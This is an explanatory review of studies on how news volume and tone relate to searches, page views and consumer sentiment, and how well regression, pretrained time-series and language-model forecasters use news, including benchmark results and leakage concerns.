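*The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* (Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues, 2020) followed Zika for the whole year, using mentions on television and in online news to estimate weekly views of Zika pages on Wikipedia in 43 states. Same-week coverage explained 63 percent of the variation in views. Adding a weighted sum of earlier coverage raised this to 76 percent, and the best-fitting weights faded over about two weeks.

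This memory term became the center of a study of the pandemic. Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues (2020), in *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic*, modeled Reddit comments and Wikipedia views in Italy, Britain, the United States and Canada from February to May 2020. With $x_t$ as news volume and $y_t$ as public interest, their model is

$$m_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} e^{-k/\tau}\,x_{t-k}, \qquad y_t = \alpha_1 x_t + \alpha_2 m_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

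The constant $\tau$ sets how long past coverage counts. Gozzi and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, which scores each candidate value on data left out of the fitting. The estimated values of $\alpha_1$ were all positive and those of $\alpha_2$ were all negative, from −0.15 to −0.48, so the same amount of news drew less interest after a period of heavy coverage. The model explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation. The memory term improved the fit for both measures in all four countries, even after a penalty for the extra variable.

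An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Let $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = -0.45$ and $\tau = 3$ days, and suppose that coverage jumps from nothing to 10 units a day and stays there. The model estimates interest of 10, 6.8, 4.5 and 2.8 on the first four days. If coverage instead rises from 10 to 12 to 13 over three days, estimated interest still falls, from 10 to 8.8 to 6.8. News coverage can therefore peak after public interest even when it is the only cause of that interest.

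That helps to explain why Gozzi and colleagues found that public attention peaked before news coverage in all four countries in the spring of 2020. *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* (Ming, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared daily searches and news in eight English-speaking countries and found that searches led by 0 to 17 days. These leads probably don't show that searches predict news. The 17-day lead was for the United States, and 17 days was the longest lag Ming, Huang and colleagues tested. The American story count also jumped at the end of March, and they acknowledge that irregular data collection might explain the size of the jump. In most of the other countries the lead was about one day, and they had smoothed the news with a seven-day average that included the three following days.

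The memory term uses only past coverage, so a forecaster can calculate it before the day's news appears. In the steady example, the forecaster knows at the end of the third day that the model will subtract 7.2 points on the fourth. The forecast still depends on the fourth day's news. The model predicts 2.8 points of interest with 10 units of coverage and 12.8 points with 20 units.

Neither study tested a forecast. Tizzoni and colleagues say they wanted to find what drives attention, not to predict it as well as possible. They tested their model on states left out of the fitting, but over the same weeks, and page views in every state correlated at 0.88 or higher with the national series. The fitting data therefore in effect already contained the rise and fall the model was estimating. Both models also omit past page views, so their high scores don't measure any gain over a persistence forecast.

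In the Zika study, case counts alone estimated page views less accurately than a constant average would have. Attention was highest in February, when health agencies raised the alarm, while American cases peaked around the end of August. A forecaster could not have replaced the news signal with official case numbers in that epidemic.

### Forecasts with and without news

Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, came closer to a matched comparison, although they had a different purpose. They wanted to estimate infections in eight countries from searches for symptoms, and therefore needed to remove the searches that came from worry. They combined the searches into one daily score $g_t$ and measured news volume $m_t$ as the share of articles about the pandemic. They then fitted two models to the previous 56 days:

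$$g_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{2} w_i\,g_{t-i},$$

$$g_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{2} w_i\,g_{t-i} + \sum_{j=0}^{2} v_j\,m_{t-j}.$$

Each model estimated the next day's score. If adding news reduced the error from $e_1$ to $e_2$, Lampos and colleagues kept only the fraction $\gamma = e_2/e_1$ of the search score and attributed the rest to concern. Otherwise, they kept the whole score. They smoothed $\gamma$ over seven days with a harmonic mean, which gives small values more weight.

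This adjustment cut the search score by 16.4 percent on average in the two weeks before and after each country's peak, and by 3.3 percent at other times. This suggests that news mattered most when interest was highest. But the second model uses $m_t$, the news from the day it is estimating, which a forecaster would not have the day before, so the 16.4 percent does not measure the gain from a forecast.

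The rule for $\gamma$ also counts the days when news helped but ignores the days when it hurt. Suppose the model without news misses by 10 points on each of four days, and the model with news misses by 8, 12, 8 and 12. Both miss by 10 points on average, so adding news does not reduce the average error. The rule still gives fractions of 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 0.89, and would cut the score by 11 percent. Some of the reduction that Lampos and colleagues report probably arises this way. Dropping $m_t$ from the second model and averaging all the errors would make their method a fair one-day-ahead test.

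### Leads of days, weeks and months

Researchers have reported longer leads, but the evidence for them is thin. One comes from Crete, where a tourist fell seriously ill with Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, in June 2025. Health authorities said that about half of the water samples from hotels linked to cases had exceeded a laboratory reporting limit, and many outlets wrongly presented this as half of the island's hotel water. Papadakis, Koufakis and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance*, collected 95 online items in nine languages and compared their timing with Google searches:

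| Country | Peak of coverage | Items per day at the peak | Peak of searches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | June 19 | 28 | June 23 | 4 days |
| Germany | June 22–23 | 2 | June 22 | 0 days |
| United Kingdom | June 20 | 5 | July 5 | 15 days |

Papadakis and colleagues attribute the 15-day British delay to later developments in the patient's case, so British readers were probably responding to new stories rather than two-week-old ones. The four-day Greek delay is more plausible as a slow response, but it is a single observation. German coverage peaked at only two items a day, and Google's sampling can shift the highest day for a term that people rarely search. A forecaster on June 19 also could not have known whether Greek coverage would rise further on June 20.

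Weekly data cannot show a lead shorter than a week. *Search interest in alleged COVID-19 treatments over the pandemic period* (Ricotta, Bents and colleagues, 2024) compared coverage in each American state's own news outlets with searches for three drugs from 2019 to 2022. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 164 percent more searches for ivermectin in the same week, 109 percent more for hydroxychloroquine and 49 percent more for remdesivir. Ricotta and colleagues could not get daily search data for the whole period, so they did not test lags. They could still have used the previous week's coverage as a predictor, but their model includes neither that nor past searches.

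A coefficient estimated on one topic may be badly wrong for another, even a closely related one. All three drugs were supposed treatments for the same disease in the same country, yet the response to coverage was more than three times as large for one as for another. Ivermectin had the least coverage and the strongest response, perhaps because people also heard about it on social media and podcasts.

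Monthly data are coarser still. Nghiem, Papworth and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of the Capacity of Google Trends to Measure Interest*, studied seven conservation topics, including climate change and deforestation, from 2004 to 2013. They differenced and prewhitened the series, checked whether news led searches by up to three months, and then fitted regressions with seasonal ARIMA errors. For climate change, orangutans and invasive species, more news went with more searches in the same month. Searches for climate change also had a much smaller link with the following month's news.

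Orangutans were the only topic for which news coverage significantly led searches, by three months. The coefficient was negative in the study's main results, so more orangutan stories in January went with fewer searches in April. Nghiem and colleagues describe the same lead as positive in one passage and negative in another. They also tested seven topics at three lead times, and about one of those 21 tests should pass at the 5 percent level by luck, so it would be unwise to forecast from this lead.

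### Events with a date

Elections, film releases and product launches are different, because forecasters can know about them months ahead. Kobayashi, Gildersleve and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Collective Anticipation and Response on Wikipedia*, examined hourly page views for 842 scheduled events, from ten days before each one to ten days after. In their model, interest grows exponentially toward a peak at time $t_p$ and then decays exponentially:

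$$D(t) = \begin{cases} a_-\,e^{(t-t_p)/\tau_-} + b_- & \text{before the peak} \\ a_+\,e^{-(t-t_p)/\tau_+} + b_+ & \text{after the peak.} \end{cases}$$

They multiply $D(t)$ by a daily cycle to allow for readers' sleeping hours. The constants $b_-$ and $b_+$ are the ordinary levels of interest before and after the event, and $a_-$ and $a_+$ are the extra interest on either side of the peak. The time constants $\tau_-$ and $\tau_+$ set how quickly that extra interest builds and fades. The table gives their medians, and how long before the peak the extra interest reaches a tenth of its final level:

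| Event | Build-up constant | Fading constant | Reaches a tenth of its final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film release | 34 hours | 87 hours | 78 hours before |
| Public holiday | 11 hours | 12 hours | 25 hours before |
| Sports event | 7.0 hours | 14 hours | 16 hours before |
| Election | 6.2 hours | 19 hours | 14 hours before |
| Football match | 1.1 hours | 6.7 hours | 2.5 hours before |

Page views alone therefore give about three days' notice of a film release and a few hours' notice of a football match. The calendar gives far more notice, and it can also help predict the size of the surge because the stage of a match is known in advance. In the Champions League, the median value of $a_-$ was 940 views an hour in the group stage, 5,500 in the knockout rounds and 27,000 for the final. The result also matters, but it isn't known in advance. Interest in losing teams faded with a median time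 constant of 1.9 hours, compared with 8.6 hours for winners.

Kobayashi and colleagues also measured how much a forecast improves when it includes the build-up before an event and the type of event. Starting one day after the peak, they predicted hourly views for the rest of the week. The sum of the absolute errors was 71 percent of total views when the model used only the data since the peak. Adding the build-up reduced this to 68 percent, and adding the type of event reduced it further to 54 percent. Three days after the peak, the error was 49 percent without the extra information and 46 percent with it. The type of event helps mainly while there is little data on the decline in views.

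They used no news data, so these figures are only a baseline for judging how much a count of preview stories improves a forecast. None of the outbreak or conservation studies measured that gain either. Preview stories seem most likely to help forecast the size of a surge. A company's next phone may attract twice as many preview stories as its last one, and twice as many searches on launch day. But most companies have launched only a few comparable products. With six past launches, even a predictor unrelated to searches would, on average, explain a fifth of the variance in launch-day searches. The forecaster also needs to check whether preview coverage improves a forecast based on searches made before the launch.

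Coverage can also warn of events that have no scheduled date. Suppose a verdict in a famous trial would raise searches by 60 points for a day, and reporters announce that the jury has begun deliberating. The chance of a verdict tomorrow rises from 2 to 30 percent, so the expected rise in searches goes from 1.2 to 18 points. If the true chance is 30 percent, using the news reduces the root-mean-square error from 32 to 27 points. However, it increases the mean absolute error from 18 to 25 points, because on seven days out of ten there is no verdict and the forecast is 18 points too high.

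The forecast with the smallest mean absolute error predicts no jump until a verdict is more likely than not, so a real warning in the news would not improve this score before then. A forecaster can keep the information by publishing the probability, such as a 30 percent chance of a 60-point jump, instead of a single number. The useful signal here is the text of the stories, because a hundred stories about the trial could appear on any day of testimony, and only the text shows that the jury has gone out.

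## Does the tone of the news add anything to its volume?

A story count is the same whether the week's stories report that a measles outbreak is spreading or that it is over. Forecasters most often capture that difference with a tone score, and how much it can help depends on what they are forecasting. Searches and page views measure attention, and both good and bad news may prompt people to search. In a survey of how people feel about a topic, good and bad news should push the answers in opposite directions.

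Nearly all the research on news tone and the public measures how people feel, usually about the economy, so even a strong result is only indirect evidence about what they search for.

### Scoring a story

Word lists, such as the ones behind GDELT's tone score, are easy to check and rerun, but they ignore context.

Counting a single word is simpler still, but it mixes tone with volume. In *Consumer Sentiment, the Economy, and the News Media*, Doms and Morin (2004) built on an index from *The Economist* that counts stories containing the word "recession". If newspapers doubled their economic coverage and kept the same mix of good and bad stories, that count would double too. Doms and Morin argue that volume itself also matters, because people are more likely to update their expectations when there is more economic news. If so, gloomy coverage changes more minds when there is more of it. In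 *The Economy, the News, and the Public*, Damstra and Boukes measured volume and tone separately in 127,120 Dutch newspaper items from 2002 to 2015.

Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2018), in *Assessing the Relationship between Economic News Coverage and Mass Economic Attitudes*, trained a classifier to measure the tone of economic news in four American newspapers. People labeled the tone of 4,000 economic articles from each newspaper, and the classifier learned which words and phrases went with each label. It then estimated the probability that each remaining article was positive. From 1980 to 2014, the monthly average of these probabilities was 27.5 percent, with a range of about 13 to 37 percent.

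A third method uses a language model to turn a headline into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and a regression to turn the embedding into a score. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, the economist Chun He (2026) compared several methods on the same Dow Jones headlines about American companies from 2004 to 2025. Each method ranked companies by their expected share return on the next trading day. The table gives the average daily rank correlation between those rankings and the actual returns.

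| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Finance word list | 0.011 |
| Ten pairs of direction words, such as up/down | 0.022 |
| Embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model | 0.024 |
| News vendor's sentiment score | 0.026 |
| Embeddings from Llama-2, a larger language model | 0.027 |
| Average past return after the same type of event | 0.033 |

All the correlations are tiny because daily stock returns are nearly unpredictable. Llama-2 did more than twice as well as the word list, but hardly better than the vendor's score. A lookup table of 873 event types, such as analyst downgrades, did better than either. The word list probably did poorly because headlines are short and many contain none of its words.

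Language-model scores also respond to details other than whether the news is good or bad. Chun He rewrote 541,008 earnings headlines, changing one detail at a time. Reversing the direction of the news, for example from "beats" to "misses", moved the Llama-2 forecast by 2.03 standard deviations. Swapping or removing the company's name moved it by about 0.75, roughly five times as much as multiplying or dividing the reported figure by ten (about 0.15).

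### Why a few stories give a noisy average

Even a perfect scorer gives an unreliable monthly figure when there are few stories. Suppose that 27.5 percent of all stories on a topic are positive in the long run. If a month has $n$ independent stories, the share of positive ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{n}}.$$

That is 0.9 percentage points for 2,500 stories, 4.5 points for 100 and 14 points for 10. The four newspapers' tone had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over 35 years. If a topic's real tone varies as much as that, about half the variance of a 100-story average is noise, and a simple regression will estimate the effect of tone at about half its true size. Boydstun and colleagues reduced the noise somewhat by averaging probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, but they still attribute some of the choppiness in their series to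 measurement error.

Copied stories make the average tone noisier. If 200 sites run one wire story and 10 sites run their own, the average is about as noisy as the average of 1.1 independent stories. A week with no stories has no tone, and filling the gap with zero treats it as a week of neutral coverage.

A forecaster can reduce the error by pulling each monthly average toward the topic's usual tone. With the figures above, the best weight on the month's own average is about $n/(n+103)$, where $n$ is the number of stories that month. The adjusted average keeps 49 percent of the month's gap from the usual tone when there are 100 stories, but only 9 percent when there are 10. Tone is therefore least useful for topics and months with few stories.

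### Economic news and consumer confidence

The economy is the best-tested case because newspapers cover it constantly and pollsters have asked about it for decades. The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, for example, includes a question on whether now is a good time to buy furniture or a refrigerator. But a weak economy makes the news more negative and the public more pessimistic, so the two should correlate even if the news has no effect on the public.

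Boydstun and colleagues tried to remove this shared cause. They predicted consumer sentiment and news tone separately from 57 economic variables, including current and earlier values of inflation, unemployment, incomes and share prices. These variables explained 85 percent of the variation in sentiment and 68 percent in tone. They then compared the unexplained parts of the two series. When unexplained tone was one point more positive, unexplained sentiment was 0.19 points higher in the same month. Sentiment carries over from month to month, so if tone stayed one point higher, sentiment would eventually rise by almost a full point.

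For a forecaster, the gain is much smaller than this suggests. In a second model, Boydstun and colleagues predicted sentiment from the 57 variables, news tone, and sentiment's own values one, six and twelve months earlier. The typical error was 3.28 points. The coefficient on tone and its standard error imply that dropping tone would raise the error by 1 percent, to about 3.32 points. Even that small gain depends on using tone from the same month as the sentiment being predicted, and the researchers measured the error on the months they used to fit the model.

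Some of the remaining link between news tone and public sentiment may also come from revisions to the economic data. Boydstun and colleagues point out that the government first reported 25,000 new jobs a month for January to October 1992, a figure since revised to 82,000. Reporters and the public had only the first reports. If those reports made both gloomy, news tone and sentiment would look too negative against the revised data, even if the coverage had no effect of its own.

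The relationship between tone and the economy can also change over time. Harris and Sojourner (2024), in *Is the economic news becoming more negative*, used economic data from 1988 to 2016 to predict the tone of American economic news. In every year from 2018 to 2022, the news was more negative than their model predicted. The average gap from 2018 to 2023 was as large as the change in tone they would expect if inflation were two percentage points higher. The gap closed in the last two quarters of their data. A forecaster who relied on the earlier relationship to interpret the news of those years would have inferred that the economy was weaker than it was.

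Feelings about the economy don't reliably predict behavior either. Harris and Sojourner cite a March 2023 survey in which 46 percent of Americans said the country was in a recession, although the economy was growing. Consumer spending rose 3.8 percent that quarter.

A single scale from negative to positive also misses other properties of the text, such as uncertainty. *Mediated uncertainty*, a study of monthly data from 1996 to 2012, found that consumer confidence fell when economic news expressed more uncertainty, even after controlling for tone.

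### Does tone or public opinion move first?

Studies disagree about whether changes in news tone come before changes in public attitudes. In *The Influence of Negative Newspaper Coverage on Consumer Confidence*, Hollanders and Vliegenthart (2009) reported that Dutch newspaper coverage from 1990 to 2008 Granger-caused consumer confidence, with more negative news followed by lower confidence. They used the stock market to control for economic conditions. When they published the study in a journal in 2011, with data to 2009, they wrote more cautiously that coverage was "associated with" confidence. The link was stronger in the months after the credit crisis began, so an average over two decades may not describe either calm periods or crises well.

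*Does newspaper coverage influence or reflect public perceptions of the economy?* (Hopkins, Kim and Kim, 2017) tested whether coverage shapes perceptions, as is commonly believed, or follows them. An earlier stage of this research, which Hopkins described on the political-science site Good Authority, covered about 150,000 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, from around 1980 to 2006. It measured tone by the monthly share of nine word stems, such as "inflat" and "unemploy". Tone did not systematically lead Americans' views of how the economy had done over the past year; if anything, those views shifted first.

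Wlezien, Soroka and Stecula (2017), in *A Cross-National Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Economic News*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly 100,000 stories over 30 years in the United States, Britain and Canada. In all three countries, the tone of the news and public opinion both followed expected changes in the economy, and the public mostly influenced the media rather than the other way around. Their earlier American study of 30,000 stories, which they summarized for LSE (2015), found links in both directions.

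Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Boydstun and colleagues found their link within the same month, which a Granger test on monthly data would largely miss. But *Economy through a lens* (2019) found that the link between the tone of British newspapers and consumer sentiment mostly lasted three months.

The studies also measured different things. Hopkins used people's judgments of the past year, which they can base on their own experience. Consumer confidence also includes expectations, which news has more room to influence. Newspapers also report the results of confidence surveys, so a fall in confidence can produce gloomy stories a few weeks later. That would make the public appear to lead the press even if reporters knew nothing else about the public mood.

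The timing is clearer for public opinion about government spending, because the main survey takes place every March. Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, compared that survey with coverage in 17 American newspapers from 1980 to 2018. For defense, welfare and health, they counted sentences about spending going up and subtracted those about it going down. Public preferences in one year predicted the next year's coverage, but a full year of coverage did not significantly predict the next year's preferences (p = 0.12). When they used only the last six months of the fiscal year, which are closest to the next survey, the estimated effect of coverage rose by about a fifth and came close to significance at the usual 5 percent level.

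### Tone in models of searches

No published study appears to have added tone to a model of searches or page views that already contains news volume and the target's own past, so the size of the gain is unknown. The studies of Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 counted stories or measured their share of coverage. A matched comparison could start from

$$y_{t+1} = c + \phi\,y_t + \beta\,x_t + \delta\,q_t + \kappa\,x_t q_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

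where $y_t$ is public interest, $x_t$ is news volume and $q_t$ is tone, measured from the topic's usual level. The baseline is the same model without the two tone terms. The product $x_t q_t$ allows for Doms and Morin's point that tone may matter more when there is more news. Since attention has no direction, a forecaster should also try the size of the change in tone regardless of its sign.

Tone may add little to a forecast based on news volume. It improved the fit by about 1 percent for consumer sentiment, which it should predict better than it predicts searches. A gain that small would also be easy to miss, because with two years of weekly data, an extra predictor has to cut the typical error in the fitted weeks by about 2 percent to be statistically significant. Tone could still add more than this, since frightening stories may prompt more searches than the same number of reassuring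 ones.

### When a score is only a label

If tone improves a forecast, the improvement may not come from recent news. Chun He tested this for stock returns by splitting each company's monthly tone score into two parts. The historical level is the company's average score over the previous 12 months, which excludes the new month's news. The deviation is the new month's score minus that level. If investors were slowly absorbing the latest news, the deviation should keep predicting returns for months.

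The score's level predicted the ranking of later returns better than its deviation did at every reported horizon, from one month to two years, for both RoBERTa and Llama-2. With Llama-2, the level accounted for 19 percent of the score's link with the next day's returns but 78 percent of its link with the next month's. After a year, the level's link with returns was still about four-fifths as strong as in the first month, while the deviation had no steady link after the first month or two.

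Chun He then built trading strategies from news that was more than three years old. The Llama-2 versions had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of about 2 in the first months and still about 0.8 three years later, when the news was more than six years old. A plausible explanation is that the score identified a type of company, such as a profitable one, whose shares tended to earn different returns. Prices are unlikely to take six years to reflect a headline. The RoBERTa versions did much worse, with ratios of 0.6 to 0.9 for four months at best and small ratios afterward.

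Llama-2's advantage may come partly from memory. Its training text runs to September 2022, so it may have learned which companies did well in the years it was supposed to forecast. Its advantage over RoBERTa in the historical level largely disappeared from 2021 on. When Chun He used a model trained only on text from before the test period, the historical level still helped, but only for the first few months.

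The same mistake is easy to make with public interest when one model covers many topics. Cancer stories are nearly always negative, and gardening stories are usually positive. If people search for cancer more than gardening every week, a negative tone will correctly predict more searches even if the news has no effect on them. Adding each topic's past searches to the baseline removes most of this false gain, because those searches already show that cancer is more popular. Past stock returns are much less effective at correcting the mistake in stock forecasts, because they show little about a company's future average return.

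The protection is also weaker when the target is growth in searches rather than their level. Coverage of a new technology may be upbeat for years while searches for it climb, and tone would then predict growth even in weeks with no news. A forecaster can check for this by replacing each week's tone with the topic's average tone over the previous year and rerunning the test. If the forecasts are just as accurate, the tone score only identifies the topic.

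## Do language models and pretrained forecasters get more out of the news?

A story count or tone score reduces a week of coverage to one number. Two newer kinds of model might do better. Pretrained time-series models can use the same numbers without anyone fitting coefficients, and language models can read the stories themselves.

### How each kind of model would use the news

An autoregressive model learns its coefficients from the series it forecasts. A pretrained time-series model is trained once on a large collection of other series, so a forecaster can give it two years of measles searches and get a forecast without any fitting. According to *$t_0$*, the best of these models now beat tuned, task-specific ones on public benchmarks, but most accept only a single series.

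The newest pretrained forecasters, including Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, also accept outside predictors, or covariates (*CovNovBench*, 2026). A user can add a column of weekly story counts, and the model infers from past weeks how searches responded, as *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) describes. But future story counts are unknown, and the earlier $t_0$ tests suggest that predictors with unknown future values help less. In *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026) gave such models data on Google searches for a university's name to forecast its enrolments. The value of outside predictors depended on the group of students and on how the predictor was built.

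A language model can take past search figures, today's date and recent articles in one prompt, so it can use details that a story count misses, such as a jury beginning to deliberate. If one story reports that a trial ends on Friday, the model can forecast a jump in searches around that day, and if another reports that the trial has been postponed by a month, it can lower the forecast for Friday. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) uses a language model to turn news text into covariates for a pretrained forecaster.

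### When a model already knows the answer

Testing a language model on past data is harder than testing a regression. A model whose training text runs to June 2024 was probably trained on reports about 2023. If a researcher gives it data up to February 2023 and asks it to forecast March, its forecast may draw on reports of what happened in March.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, measured this effect on 120 weekly Google search series. These series are part of TimesX, a benchmark that pairs numbers with dated news. The table gives scaled errors, where lower is better, before and after June 2024, when the two language models' knowledge ends:

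| Model | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained time-series model | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained time-series model | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The time-series models, which had not trained on these series, did about equally well in both periods, so the later months were not much harder to forecast. Gemini beat TimesFM on the older data but lost to it on the newer data, so a researcher who tested only on the older data would have picked the wrong model.

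Telling a language model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes and still measured a 52 percent gap in Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts.

News searches can also return information from after the forecast date. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) limited its news search by date but still received some later articles, which had to be deleted. Publication dates are unreliable too. In the 17.4 million articles used for *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so the paper relied on the date when a web crawler collected each article. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists checked 500 forecasting tasks and found later information in 8.6 percent of them. The share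 fell to 1.6 percent when *LEAF* kept only events whose date and accuracy two AI fact-checkers had both confirmed.

Strict date limits make the strongest models the hardest to test. *Nexus* (2026) left out newer models because their training data overlapped the test period. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as Epoch AI says ForecastBench does. Neither the training data nor a search can then contain the answers, but researchers have to wait for the results.

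### Forecasts of Google searches

TimesX is the closest test of whether reading the news improves forecasts of public interest. Each forecast predicts the next 12 weeks from 96 weeks of history. The language models also receive holidays, a summary of related series and the ten most recent news events announced before the forecast. Besides searches, the benchmark includes 70 daily series of commodity prices and exchange rates.

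Across all 190 series, the error relative to a seasonal forecast was 0.645 for TimesFM, which used only numbers, 0.650 for Gemini, which was given the text, and 0.619 for the average of their forecasts. TimesFM ranked above Gemini in 11 of the 12 groups of search topics. The exception was shopping, where Gemini probably benefited from information about sale dates. The averaged forecast ranked first in seven of the 12 groups, but the news may not be the reason, since averaging two good models with different errors often reduces error by itself.

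Liu and colleagues also varied what Gemini received:

| Information given besides past values | Error, all 190 series |
|---|---|
| Description of the series | 0.787 |
| Description and dates | 0.670 |
| Description, dates and news events | 0.674 |
| Description, dates and related series | 0.674 |
| All of these | 0.650 |

Dates and holidays produced most of the gain. Adding only news to them brought no further improvement, but news cut the error by 3.6 percent when Gemini also had the related series. That figure may overstate the benefit of news, because AI agents collected the events by finding peaks in each series and then looking for news that explained them. A story published before the forecast date could have been included because of a peak that came after that date.

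Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, extended the same benchmark to March 2026 and tested forecasts made from September 2025 on, after every model's training data ended. They scaled the errors differently, so the figures for search series are not comparable with those above:

| Method | News text | Error on searches |
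|---|---|---|
| Seasonal forecast | No | 1.437 |
| Llama 3.3 | Yes | 1.274 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 1.256 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 1.166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 1.164 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with written advice | Yes | 1.110 |
| Computer program with a final check by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 1.042 |

Claude with the news did no better than Chronos-2 without it. The written advice came from another language model, which studied earlier forecasts and their errors and wrote up to 1,000 words of rules. Under one set of rules for searches, the forecast starts from the same weeks a year earlier, recent spikes fade, and news counts only if it concerns a dated event within the forecast period. The program in the last row applies rules of this kind and also uses a pretrained model. Mombaerts and colleagues credit its low error on searches to a better comparison with the previous year, which requires no news.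 For forecasts only three weeks ahead, no method was clearly best on searches.

They also removed the news and the background description from Llama's prompt. Without advice, its combined error on searches, commodities and currencies rose from 1.043 to 1.162. With the best advice, it fell from 0.776 to 0.761. The text therefore reduced the error by about 10 percent when Llama had no advice, but didn't help when Llama had good numerical rules. They don't report this test for searches alone.

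The news was more useful for writing the rules. Forecasts had an error of 0.741 when the advice-writing model could read the news behind past errors, and 0.768 when it could not. One rule it learned was that a major dated event about the exact topic justifies a forecast 30 to 60 percent above normal in the week or two around it.

### Swapping the real text for other text

Comparing a model with its text input switched on and off can mislead, because the switch may change something else. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that combine text with numbers, on data from nine fields including health and energy. Switching off the text input raised the squared error of two systems by 1.9 and 7.5 percent, but it also turned off a column of numbers that held a simple forecast from the series' own past. Leaving the input on and replacing the real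 text with a blank, a fixed phrase, text from another date or text on another subject changed the error by less than 0.2 percent. The third system had shown no gain from text.

Those systems used older text encoders, and the text barely changed from one date to the next. Better text can help a more capable model. When Liu and colleagues wrote new event descriptions for the same data, Gemini's error fell by 7.3 percent.

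Other swap tests found larger effects. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of electricity prices in five zones, researchers paired each day's official notices with the wrong day 1,000 times. In forecasts of unusually high prices, the median error was 20.7 percent lower with the correct notices than with the mismatched ones. But the mismatched notices did worse than no text in all five zones, so the gain over a model without text must be smaller. *Unlocking the Value of Text* (2026) reports squared errors 27.5 percent lower with real text than with random text on energy data, and 12.8 percent lower on social data. These figures may also overstate the gain over using no text, for the same reason. In *Fidel-TS* (2025), random text did about as badly as no text, which makes its comparison of real and random text fairer.

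LEAF shows that the gain depends on what is being forecast. For hourly weather three days ahead, news and other reported events cut Claude Opus 5's mean absolute error from 0.808 to 0.639. Chronos-2, which used only numbers, had an error of 0.693. For electricity, events cut Claude's error from 0.484 to 0.423, compared with 0.474 for Chronos-2. The other four language models were less accurate than Chronos-2 on both tasks, even with the events. For stock prices, repeating the last value beat every model. Weather reports often contain a professional forecast, which probably explains part of the gain on weather, but news about measles rarely includes a forecast of searches.

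### Bots against professional forecasters

The largest recent test on future events is Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions on subjects such as Tesla deliveries, elections and the weather. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

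For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score compares the probabilities $p$ that the two teams gave:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}.$$

The bots averaged −1.25 points against the professionals, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow lead could be chance. The gap is equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome a probability of 69.1 percent every time the professionals gave it 70 percent. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

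The tournament offers only weak evidence on how much the news contributed. Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, and different ways of searching for information. The bot that used AskNews, a news search service, scored higher than the one that did no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Metaculus also cites a separate live test of a system called AIA Forecaster, in which removing search made the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, 3.6 times as large. A bot can learn from a news search that something has already happened, which matters more for a yes-or-no event than for a search index that the forecaster can look up.

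### Tournament questions about Google Trends

Metaculus has asked its human forecasters about Google Trends. *What will Substack's Google Trends index be at end of 2022?* (2022) asked for the index value itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. Ratios are safer to ask about because Google rescales index values for each request. Metaculus also asked whether total interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, would be at least 20 percent as high in 2030 as in 2017, and its forecasters gave this a 79 percent chance.

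In Metaculus's *What will Google Trends search interest for Donald Trump be* (2021), forecasters predicted interest in July 2024 as a percentage of its level in November 2016. The median forecast was 46 percent, but the actual figure was above 50, the top of the scale. A gunman wounded Trump at a rally that month.

A fourth question was when interest in "China protests" would peak within a 30-day window. The median answer of 21 Metaculus forecasters was December 3, 2022, but the peak came on November 28.

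No tournament organizer appears to have published a separate score for bots on Google Trends questions, so it is unclear whether they beat a forecast of no change. To test this, an organizer could fix the search term, country and time window, ask for the percentage change in search interest from the day of the forecast, and score a forecast of no change alongside the bots.
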